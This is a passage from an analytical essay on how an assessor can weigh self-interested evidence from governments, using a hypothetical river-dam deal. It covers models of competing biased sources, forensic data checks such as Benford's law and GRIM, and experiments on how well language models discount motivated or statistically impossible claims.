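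Averaging does better in Emons and Fluet's model in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*. An arbiter has to set a sum, such as the damages one party owes the other. Both parties know the right sum, and the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size. If the arbiter hears both parties, each distorts its figure half as much as it would if heard alone, because its report has half the influence. The arbiter recovers the exact sum either way, but the two parties together spend half as much on lying as one would alone.

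Suppose a lone source in the river deal would distort its estimate of the harm by 200. With both sides reporting, the upstream states would say 380 and the outside state 580, and the average would be 480, the true harm. The biases cancel only because the two sides gain equally from moving the estimate and lose equally by lying. If the outside state lost only a quarter as much by lying, it would add 400 instead of 100. The average of 380 and 880 is 630, which would sink the deal. An assessor could correct for the difference only if it knew how much each government loses by lying, which is the same problem it had with a single source.

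Unlike Vaccari's decision-maker, this arbiter makes no mistakes, largely because the arbiter can adjust the sum to every small change in the reports instead of choosing between yes and no. Emons and Fluet also assume that the sum has no upper or lower limit, so sources don't crowd together at the top of the scale. On these assumptions, two biased governments are more useful for setting compensation than for deciding whether a deal should go ahead.

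In Emons and Fluet's model, a party heard alone exaggerates as much to a clever arbiter as to a credulous one. Letting two parties report in turn might reduce the lying, because the threat that the second will answer an exaggeration with its own can keep both honest. But both could still lie, and Emons and Fluet say it is unclear why the parties would settle on honesty instead.

### What happens in the laboratory

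In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) had 192 students play a game much like Vaccari's. In each of 30 rounds, two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a third player guessed whether it was positive or negative. One sender earned more if the guess was "positive" and the other if it was "negative", and each paid a penalty proportional to the size of any lie. In one version both senders reported to the third player, and in the other only one did.

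The guesser was right 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two, so the second sender hardly helped. The total spent on lying more than doubled, from 86 points per group to 182. With two senders, the guesser was right 95% of the time when the reports had the same sign, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the signs differed. Overall accuracy was still higher than the 62% that the theory predicts when both senders gamble, mainly because the senders lied less often than predicted. Governments with billions at stake may lie more often than these students, who were playing for a few euros.

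Albertazzi and colleagues report mixed results from other experiments. In two studies of free, uncheckable messages about a single quantity, adding a second expert did not improve decisions. In a study where senders could withhold information but not falsify it, competition led to more disclosure, though not full disclosure. These results fit the theory fairly well. A rival helps most when it can produce evidence that the other side can't fake, and an assessor that receives only two contradictory assertions may be no better off than with one.

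### Each side knows a different part

In most of these models, both sides know the same facts. In the river deal, each government knows a different factor of the harm and can't reliably expose the other's lie, so the assessor has to rely on a single source for each factor. A naive assessor, who was safe when both governments held the flow study, is no longer safe. Each government is also the only one influencing the assessor's estimate of its own factor, so Emons and Fluet's reason for expecting smaller lies no longer applies.

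Each side's lie may even give the other more reason to lie, because the harm is the lost flow multiplied by the cost per percentage point. If the assessor accepts a cost of 90 per point instead of 40, every point of lost flow that the upstream states hide lowers the estimate by 90 instead of 40, so the outside state's exaggeration more than doubles the upstream states' reward for lying.

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which rivals with separate information reveal nothing. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug will work for them, or reveal nothing. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. The companies' shares of all patients are:

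| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reveals nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Company A sells more by revealing nothing, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent, even though both would sell more if both revealed information. If each company could also test its rival's drug, each would want to, and patients could learn everything.

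Gentzkow and Kamenica studied parties who choose what tests to run and can't hide or alter the findings. They proved that competition is guaranteed not to reveal less than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party could produce alone all the evidence they could produce together. The river deal doesn't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The governments may still reveal something, since their interests differ from the drug companies'.

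An assessor can try to restore some of it by asking each government to open its evidence to the other. The outside state's engineers could run the upstream states' reservoir model with their own assumptions, and the upstream states' economists could visit the farms. The reviewers of Pöyry's report on the Xayaburi dam found serious faults in it without collecting new data, so seeing an opponent's reasoning can be useful even without access to the river. Satellite images also show each side some of the other's facts, as do gauges at the border once the dams are running.

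The economist Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased sources can reveal everything if the question has several dimensions, even when nobody can check their claims and lying carries no penalty. The assessor asks each source only about matters on which it has no reason to mislead. Suppose the assessor must settle both how much water the dams release and in which month. If the upstream states are biased only about the amount and the outside state only about the month, the assessor can ask the upstream states about the month and the outside state about the amount.

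This helps less in the river deal than its two factors, flow and cost, might suggest. Both governments care about these factors only because of the total harm, and they want to push that total in opposite directions, so neither is a disinterested witness about anything that matters to the other. Battaglini's method also requires each government to know the facts about which it has no bias, and its opponent may be the only one who knows them. Vaccari points out that a yes-or-no decision leaves the decision-maker with no extreme option for punishing both sources when they contradict each other.

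The method could still be useful in a deal with many terms, where governments may have strong views on some and none on others. It also has some experimental support. Albertazzi and colleagues report that in one study, where the question had several dimensions, two senders passed on more information than one. In another, which used a specially designed setting, senders revealed nearly all their information.

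### How many voices are there?

The number of submissions is a poor guide to the number of independent sources. The two upstream states both want the deal, so their agreement that the harm is 80 is no stronger evidence than one government's claim. An assessor that counted their estimates separately would average 80, 80 and 1,800, and get 653. If the two states recruited another ally to repeat the figure without new evidence, the average would fall to 510 and the deal would pass.

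Outside states can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose five downstream governments each report serious harm, and each report is twice as likely if the harm is serious as if it is minor. If serious and minor harm were equally likely beforehand, five independent reports would raise the probability of serious harm to 97%. If all five governments copied the same consultant's study, their reports should count as one, and the probability should be only 67%. The assessor therefore needs to trace each figure to the measurement or model that produced it before counting it as separate evidence.

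The states making a deal may also disagree about something that matters to the assessor. For example, a state that buys electricity from a dam wants to know whether low flows will interrupt the supply, while the state selling it may prefer to sound confident. The buyer's questions about dry years could provide evidence neither government meant to share with the outside state.

Sometimes the assessor hears only one side because the other can't afford to take part. In Emons and Fluet's model, the arbiter hears both parties when presenting a case is cheap, one when it is expensive, and neither when it costs more than the information is worth. A poor outside state may have to spend heavily on hydrologists, farm surveys and translations of the upstream states' documents before it can submit anything.

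The assessor should then read little into that party's silence, just as it would with a ministry that had probably never done a study. It would learn far more by paying for a damage study, as the UN Compensation Commission did for claims against Iraq, than by inviting comment again.

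## Can distortion be detected in the evidence itself?

An assessor who has no gauge on the river and can't pay for a study can still check the submissions for figures that cannot be right. Most of these checks need only arithmetic and careful reading, which an AI system can do cheaply across thousands of pages.

### Water and money have to balance

The water that enters a reservoir must flow out, evaporate, seep away or stay there. In the river deal, the upstream states reported a 4% cut in dry-season flow, from 917 to 880 cubic metres per second. Over a 150-day dry season, that is about 0.48 billion cubic metres. Suppose their own engineering annex shows the reservoirs gaining 1.4 billion cubic metres over the same months and losing another 0.15 billion to evaporation. The dams must then take 1.55 billion cubic metres out of the river, which is about 120 per second, or 12% of a normal flow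 of 1,000. The water balance therefore shows that the 917 baseline, which came from a drought decade, is too low.

The upstream states could close the gap by adding 83 cubic metres per second of inflow from ungauged tributaries. Governments can make a similar adjustment in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world, which has a line for "errors and omissions" that makes the two sides match. Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do countries falsify economic data strategically?*, note that governments have some leeway with their figures as long as they can put the discrepancy there. An assessor should therefore check the size of the balancing item. Here, the unmeasured inflow would be more than twice the cut that the upstream states admit to.

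### Scope and precision

To check a study's scope, the assessor lists the ways a project could cause harm and how far each could reach, then compares that list with the places, months and effects the study covers. Sediment loss can reach a delta hundreds of kilometres away, so a study that stops 10 kilometres below the dam, as at Xayaburi, can't rule out harm there. A developer can evade this check by drawing the study's boundary at the sea and taking two water samples beyond the border. The assessor then has to judge whether those samples can support the study's conclusion.

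Suppose the outside state surveys 60 farms and finds that 45 of them, or 75%, would lose a crop. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives 75% ± 11 percentage points, or 64% to 86%. To report a margin of 2 points, the state would have needed a sample of about 1,800 farms. The interval accounts only for chance, so a ministry that picked the 60 driest farms would get the same interval.

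Some reported figures are mathematically impossible. For example, the share of a group of 60 farms can't round to 76%, because 45 farms are 75% and 46 are 77%. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) describes a test called GRIM that applies this idea to averages. If 25 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, their average can be 6.96 or 7.00 but not 6.98. When the test's inventors tried it on psychology articles, about half contained at least one impossible average. Most of these were probably careless errors, so an impossible figure is a reason to ask for the raw data, not proof of fraud. Finding an impossible figure helps only if the assessor then stops relying on it, which AI systems don't always do.

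GRIM detects little when a group has more than about 100 people, because almost any average is then possible. A source can also avoid impossible averages by inventing the individual answers and calculating the averages from them. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that nobody designed such checks for papers that a language model writes from start to finish, including the tables.

### Digit tests

In many large collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with digit *d* as

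P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Growth is one reason. A quantity that grows 5% a year takes about 14 years to go from 100 to 200 but only two to go from 900 to 1,000. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits too evenly. According to *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026), the economist Hal Varian first noticed in 1972 that the law might expose fraud in data submitted to support public planning decisions, which is close to the assessor's problem.

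Michalski and Stoltz applied the law to the quarterly balance-of-payments figures that countries sent to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 1989–2007. The data as a whole fitted. They then grouped countries by how much each had to gain from hiding bad news. A government that has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate, for example, may fear that a bad figure will make investors flee. The results for their main sample were:

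| Group | Chance of so large a deviation if Benford's law holds |
|---|---|
| Fixed exchange rate | Below 1% |
| Fixed rate and budget deficit | 0.02% |
| Fixed rate and budget surplus | 70.6% |
| Current-account deficit | 0.2% |
| Current-account and budget deficits | 0.007% |

Countries with floating exchange rates passed in every grouping. Each quarter's figures tend to resemble the previous quarter's, which can make honestly reported data fail, so Michalski and Stoltz also drew 1,000 random samples from each group that was large enough, each containing a tenth of the group's data, and tested those. They also dropped countries one at a time to check that no single country was responsible for the main results.

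An earlier IMF paper, *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor Campos, 2009), was more sceptical. It compared digit tests with the IMF's own ratings of countries' statistics, found only a weak link, and questioned whether the tests measured quality. It argued that a country may fail a test because of a sharp structural shift in its economy. Michalski and Stoltz interpreted the weak link differently. They suggested that governments with good statistical offices may sometimes falsify data, in which case a country could fail the tests even though it collects data well.

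The comparison by motive is the better evidence, because poor data collection alone would not obviously make fixed-rate countries with deficits fail and those with surpluses pass. But the groups differ in other ways, and Michalski and Stoltz tried many groupings. Their method also can't show which country falsified its figures, when, or by how much, whereas an assessor usually has to judge one government's data.

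*Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) ranked euro states by how far their deficit data deviated from Benford's law, and Greece's deviated most. This is encouraging for the method, but the scandal was already public. In late 2009, Greece's incoming prime minister had announced that the deficit was about 12.5% of GDP, not 3.7% (Harford, *Look out for No. 1*, 2011). Rauch and colleagues proposed using such a ranking to decide whom to audit first, which is safer than using it to decide who lied.

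Digit tests need a lot of data. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated how much of a dataset must be false before the standard test can be expected to flag it. The share is about 39% for 100 numbers, 13% for 1,000, and under 0.5% for a million. Some honest data don't follow Benford's law either. Benford's own list of 91 atomic weights deviates from it as much as a list in which 46% of the numbers are false. The test would be useless on a gauge in the river deal, where honest dry-season flows between 880 and 1,100 can start only with 8, 9 or 1.

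Benford's law is also not hard to imitate. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, simulated a forger who draws each first digit from Benford's law and invents the remaining digits. The ordinary first-digit test flagged about 1% of these datasets, the same rate as for honest ones. New tests that also examine the later digits did much better, but their success depended on how the forger invented those digits. With 500 numbers, the combined tests caught over half the forged datasets in one common scenario, nearly all in some others and under a tenth in the hardest.

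### What the government told someone else

A government often has to describe the same facts to a lender, its parliament or another treaty body, and may have a different motive each time. Suppose the outside state tells the assessor that each percentage point of lost flow costs 90, but told a development bank last year that the cost was 30. It wanted to look creditworthy to the bank and wants to look badly harmed now, so the true cost probably lies in between. If an independent gauge shows a 12% cut in flow, the harm is probably between 360 and 1,080. The WTO arbitrators made a similar comparison in Antigua's gambling case.

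Two filings can differ for innocent reasons, such as different years, prices or definitions. Deleanu (2017), in *Do Countries Consistently Engage in Misinforming the International Community about Their Efforts*, examined statistics on money laundering that 27 EU governments had supplied to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat published them in two reports, and some figures for the overlapping years didn't match. Deleanu used the later figures, assuming they contained fewer mistakes, but acknowledged that some governments might have presented faked figures as mistakes. An assessor should keep both versions and ask what changed between them.

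This check fails if the loan documents are secret, or if the government gives everyone the same false figure. Giving everyone the same false figure can be expensive, because an outside state that told its lenders its farms were close to ruin might pay more to borrow.

### Changing a model's assumptions

If a government submits a working model, the assessor can rerun it with other reasonable assumptions and see which ones drive the result. *Measurement Error and Counterfactuals in Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2023) suggests a useful version of this for trade models, which is to find the smallest error in the data that would overturn the conclusion. In the river deal, the outside state's model rests on two convenient choices:

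| Assumptions | Flow cut | Cost per point | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 20% | 90 | 1,800 |
| Normal baseline instead of a wet decade | 12% | 90 | 1,080 |
| Average cost instead of drought-year cost | 20% | 40 | 800 |
| Both changes | 12% | 40 | 480 |

An assessor that changed one assumption at a time would find that the harm always exceeded the deal's value of 600, and might call the result robust. The result reverses only when the assumptions are changed together. An AI system can run thousands of combinations, but it still has to decide which are reasonable, and it can't tell that from how many runs favour each side.

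A government can prevent a rerun by submitting only a printed summary of the results. It can also supply the model but process the raw data beforehand, so that the wet decade is built into the input file. Or it can leave an effect out of the model, so that changing the settings won't reveal it.

### Reports with a common origin

Submissions that rely on the same study may not cite it, but shared oddities can reveal the connection. Independent surveys are unlikely to produce exactly the same figure of 11,340 hectares at risk, or to misspell a village's name in the same way. A report that 24,711 acres will dry out is giving 10,000 hectares converted into acres, so the figure probably comes from a round estimate despite its apparent precision.

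A copied figure can still be true, and two honest ministries may both use the same census. A source that wants to hide that its reports share an origin can have an AI system reword each one and vary the numbers slightly. Asking each government for its survey forms and dates is harder to evade, because the source would have to invent records for every supposedly separate study.

### Mirror statistics

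Trade deals allow a partial outside check, because most shipments appear twice, as one country's exports and another's imports. These "mirror" figures rarely match. The UN's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) give three main reasons: import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, countries use different rules for naming the trading partner, and they differ in which goods they count. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) calls re-exports, which are goods that pass through a third country, the largest source of distortion in merchandise trade statistics. *Separating Time-Varying Network Composition from Predictive Dependence under Noisy Network Measurement* (2026) puts the average gap among 18 economies at 0.20 log points, or about 22%, so a gap of that size is not a sign of fraud.

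A gap between two records of the same trade is more suspicious if it grows with the reward for lying. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Evasion, as measured by the gap, rose 3% with each additional percentage point of tax. Freight costs can also create a gap, but they wouldn't normally rise with the tax rate. The study covers tax evasion by traders, so it is little evidence of how often governments falsify trade data.

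Mirror records may also lack the detail that matters. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) found that partners' records confirmed a shift in Russia's trade towards the Pacific, but none listed a Russian port. And comparing two reports can't reveal an error that both contain. If the two upstream states agree to understate how much electricity one sells to the other, their records will match.

### How much should a failed test count?

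Suppose governments have doctored 30% of the datasets an assessor receives, and a test flags 80% of the doctored ones and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 datasets, the test flags 240 of the 300 doctored ones and 70 of the 700 honest ones, so a flagged dataset has a 77% chance (240 / 310) of being doctored. If governments had doctored only 5% of the datasets, that chance would be 30%.

Now suppose that half the datasets come from states with poor records, where rounding, gaps and copying errors make the test flag 50% of honest datasets. The share of doctored datasets is still 30% in both groups:

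| Source of the data | Doctored datasets flagged | Honest datasets flagged | Probability that a flagged dataset is doctored |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with good records | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| States with poor records | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Both together | 80% | 30% | 53% |

An assessor that applied the 77% figure to every state would treat flagged data from poorly documented states as probably fraudulent, when that data is probably honest. Such states will often be poorer, and the honest ones would be flagged five times as often as honest states with good records.

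These rates are invented, but the problem is real. When Barabesi and colleagues rounded unmanipulated simulated data to two digits, their new tests flagged between 76% and 100% of the datasets until the researchers corrected for the rounding. Michalski and Stoltz found that countries with weak rule of law or high corruption also tended to fail the first-digit test, though their main results held when they excluded the worst-governed countries.

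If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, two flags on a state with good records would raise the probability of doctoring to 96%. But heavy rounding can trigger several tests at once, so the second flag may add almost nothing.

A better test uses the same ministry's figures on something it has no reason to falsify. If its rainfall tables are as untidy as its flow tables, the cause is probably poor record-keeping. Deleanu describes a later study in which Rauch and colleagues made this comparison for EU governments and found that social security statistics deviated less from Benford's law than deficit statistics did. Deleanu's own study also compared situations with and without a motive to cheat. It found anomalies consistent with manipulation, but she did not consider them conclusive.

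### Distortions that leave no trace

Tests of the digits or the arithmetic cannot show that a result is the most favourable of thirty model runs, or that a cost is accurate only for drought years. The assessor can notice that something is missing only if it knows what a complete study would contain.

Horizons' *How countries manipulate economic data* reports on research by Roberto Aragão and Lukas Linsi, who interviewed finance ministers and officials. They identified four strategies: manipulating raw data, exploiting leeway in the methods, optimising estimates and falsifying the final figures. Forensic tests mainly check for altered raw data and invented totals. A government that exploits its choice of method or estimate can publish every step and still get the answer it wants. Linsi adds that governments often don't know the exact figures, so there may be no clear line between an acceptable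 adjustment and manipulation.

Michalski and Stoltz acknowledge that their test would miss a country that falsified its data by multiplying every figure by the same number. A water balance would miss this too, because if a ministry halves the inflow, the outflow and the change in storage, the figures still balance. The assessor could detect the change only by comparing the figures with a fixed fact, such as the known volume of the reservoir.

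A clean result therefore deserves little weight when the source has the skill to fake one. If a careful forger can cut the test's detection rate from 80% to 10%, the same rate at which it flags honest data, then neither a flag nor a pass changes the assessor's initial estimate of 30%. A wealthy government can hire people who know how to do this, while an honest ministry with paper records and two hydrologists may keep failing the test.

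## Do current AI systems discount motivated evidence?

After an assessor finds a fault in a submission, it still has to rely on that submission less. Researchers have tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do this. The sources in these tests are mostly advertisers, salespeople and analysts, and hardly any are governments. Models account for a source's motive fairly well when the text states it, but much less well when they have to notice it among other material.

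### When the motive is spelled out

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first used a game in which two players saw pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one colour than the other. The second player had harder pictures, and could revise its estimate after seeing either a number the first player offered as advice or the first player's real answer, which it had "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, they moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, and they moved less when the players were competing. But they were more trusting when they wrote out their reasoning first, moving more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions, compared with about 35% for people.

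The second experiment reused the human study of advice about credit cards, houses and medical treatment, with the same range of advisers and bonuses. Each AI model rated how much it trusted the adviser, how attractive the bonus was to the adviser, and how good the recommended option was. Wu and colleagues entered the first two ratings into the rational model of vigilance and measured how well its predictions correlated with the third, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

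| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The bottom three did worse, and all are "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.79 when choosing for itself but −0.14 when helping a user choose, which is closer to an assessor's job.

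The high correlations show that a model's trust falls in the right cases, but not that it falls by the right amount. A model that always made a tenth of the proper correction could still have a correlation of 1, and in the river deal it would accept nearly all of the outside state's exaggeration. The test may also have been easier than a real case, because each model rated all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus in a single conversation and could easily see what the experimenters were varying.

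### When the motive is buried in a longer text

Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B the transcripts of 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. The models made the same three ratings, each in a separate conversation. Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the AI models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and question format, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The highest correlation was still only 0.31. Correlations also seemed to be lower for longer transcripts. Even with the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one format was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and roughly zero for the longest.

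Part of the fall may be due to the test itself, because sponsors had paid for every segment. The motives therefore differed less than in the earlier experiment, and small differences are harder to track. The models may have lowered their ratings of all the products and still shown a low correlation. An assessor faces the same difficulty, though, since nearly every government that writes to it has a stake in the deal.

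*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which the source had an obvious interest in one answer. Models were given transcripts of 100 sales calls and asked whether each deal fitted the customer's budget and timetable. The sales representative said the timetable was feasible in all 100 calls and that the budget was sufficient in 76. In 31 cases, the company's own price list or installation policy contradicted the representative. When seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, read only the transcripts, each accepted the false claim in 87% to 97% of those 31 cases.

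A careful reader might have given the same answers, even though they look extremely credulous. A claim that the representative makes in every call carries no information. The budget claim was no better, since representatives made it in 57 of the 77 calls where the budget was sufficient (74%) and in 19 of the 23 where it was not (83%). A reader who ignored the representatives would have had only the base rate to go on, and because most of the deals were fine, the best guess each time would have been to approve. A good assessor would instead ask for the price list. Balakavi acknowledges that the design can't prove the claims caused the errors.

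The price list did not help the older models much. When Balakavi gave GPT-4o the prices and the policy, its share of fully correct answers fell from 53% to 20%, because it began to reject sound deals as well. Results were better when the model only extracted the facts, such as quantities and the stated budget, and a short program did the arithmetic. With GPT-4o-mini, 85% of answers were fully correct under this method, compared with 43% when the model did the arithmetic from the same extracted facts. For Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was small, 80% with the program and 76% without it.

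An assessor could check a reservoir's water balance in this way, with the model reading the engineering annex and a program adding up the flows. But the method needs an exact rule, and no written policy specifies whether to measure the flow cut against a normal decade or a dry one.

### Impossible statistics

The evidence in a dossier is usually more technical than a sales pitch. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models on invented workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of the same number. The number was the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. In some versions, one source, an analyst, gave only a figure. In others, the analyst also described a method, either without supporting statistics or with statistics that were sometimes impossible.

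They measured the analyst's pull with a *source preference index*:

index = (*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. Suppose the analyst says the company keeps 75% of its customers and the other sources give 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. An estimate of 46% scores 0, an estimate of 75% scores 1, and an estimate of 60.5% scores 0.5.

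In the impossible version of this chat, the analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and claimed a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The formula used for the farm survey gives about 73.3% to 76.7%, which is more than 50 times as wide. When a model saw the claim alone and had to review its statistics, it identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chats, though, impossible statistics had about 74% of the effect of valid ones, averaged over the three topics. For example, if a description of the method gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55.

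Results vary widely by topic, which the average doesn't show. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the answer, which would be 25% if all four had equal weight.

| Topic and flaw | Flaw identified when shown alone | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers kept: interval far too narrow | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
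| Advertising: *p*-value too small for the number of areas tested | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease: correlation higher than the data allow | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On customers, Opus gave the analyst no extra credit for impossible statistics. It arguably should have trusted the analyst less than one who reported no statistics, because an impossible figure is either a serious mistake or an invention. On advertising, Opus usually missed the flaw even when it saw the claim alone, so it lacked the knowledge to object. The disease result is the most worrying, because Opus nearly always spotted the flaw when it saw the claim alone, yet in the chat the impossible correlation gave the analyst more influence than the valid one.

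The models sometimes noticed the fault and relied on the source anyway. Pradhan and Goley used another AI system to classify the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In the customer chats with impossible statistics, Opus questioned the statistics 15% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned them 29% of the time and still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those cases. In one trace, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the same analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous. So a warning in an assessor's report does not show that the final estimate takes the fault into account.

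Telling the models to be careful had no meaningful effect. Telling them to check whether each source's statistics were consistent made some of them more sceptical, but often of everything. That instruction lowered Sonnet's index by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones. The strongest prompt was a checklist that named the kinds of fault to look for, which a real user could seldom write in advance. It changed the index as follows:

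| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective judgement, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That conclusion is fair for Sonnet but seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, which lost little of its trust in valid statistics. The last two models trusted both kinds more.

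To explain the blanket distrust, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. When a model was given a claim alone, the classifiers could usually tell valid figures from impossible ones, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the claim appeared among four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models' internal activity still reflected whether a passage sounded like competent analysis and whether it contained statistics. If that activity no longer distinguishes good figures from bad ones, an instruction to be strict can only make the model stricter with all of them. Pradhan and Goley could not rule out a signal too complex for their classifiers to find, and they did not examine the Claude or GPT models in this way.

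The isolated test has its own weakness, because all six models also found something to criticise in every valid claim they reviewed. A ministry with sound data would therefore get a list of objections too, and the assessor would have to work out which mattered.

### Declared interests

The same chats tested whether the models responded to conflicts of interest. Disclosing a conflict moved the index by only 0.018 on average, and in the analyst's favour, while a description of the method with valid statistics moved it by 0.445. People seem to react more strongly to conflicts of interest. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it was privately funded.

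This is weak evidence that models ignore motives, because many of the disclosures were poor. In the customer chats, the analyst mentioned having built the same forecasting tool when first bringing the company to the firm, which suggests a stake in the deal but also relevant experience. In some of the disease chats, the supposed conflict of interest was that the analyst's model had predicted a previous surge two weeks before the official system did, which is a reason to trust the analyst. A model might respond quite differently to a plain statement that the government behind a flow study will earn 600 from the dams.

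### Track records and copied evidence

An assessor may also know how accurate a source has been. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models on them. In the main test, two observers disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and counted how often the model's choice changed with them.

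If the observers are as accurate now as they were in the past, the better observer's answer is seven times as likely to be right as wrong. The other observer does no better than a coin toss, so its report adds no information. A model that had to choose, and had no other reason to prefer either side, should always pick the better observer's answer, which would give a swap effect of 100 percentage points.

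Nearly all the stronger models could say which observer had the better record. They differed enormously in whether they used it:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | One speaker repeats a report | A second speaker passes on the same evidence | The second speaker has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
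| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | −7 | 8 | 20 |

The last three columns show how many percentage points each change added to the share of choices for the side making the reports. The same evidence was first repeated, then came from a second speaker, and finally that speaker had separate evidence. An ideal assessor would respond only to the separate evidence. GPT-5.4 came close, although it almost ignored track records. Opus 4.7 moved 27 points over the first two changes combined, as much as it moved for the separate evidence. If five downstream governments submitted the same consultant's study, Opus 4.7 might well count it more than once.

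A model that does well in one experimental design may not do well in another. In a second design, Zhang and colleagues varied the observers' records, the quality of the evidence and its origin together. Whether reports shared an origin changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. The observers' records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, which left little room for the other factors to have an effect.

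Prompts helped two of the three models tested. Repeating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to about 65 points in both. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues tried these prompts on only those three models, so the prompts may not work as well on others.

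These models were given the track records. Models do worse when they have to recall a source's reputation, according to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, including many about World Bank statistics. It then told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure, often wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. Over about 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at revising their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at judging sources. Instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source's reliability before answering.

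Governments seldom have a track record like that of the observers in these scenarios. Nobody has checked eight of a ministry's dam forecasts against what happened downstream, and the accuracy of its rainfall tables is weak evidence of how accurately it will report a harm it may have to pay for.

### The name on the letterhead

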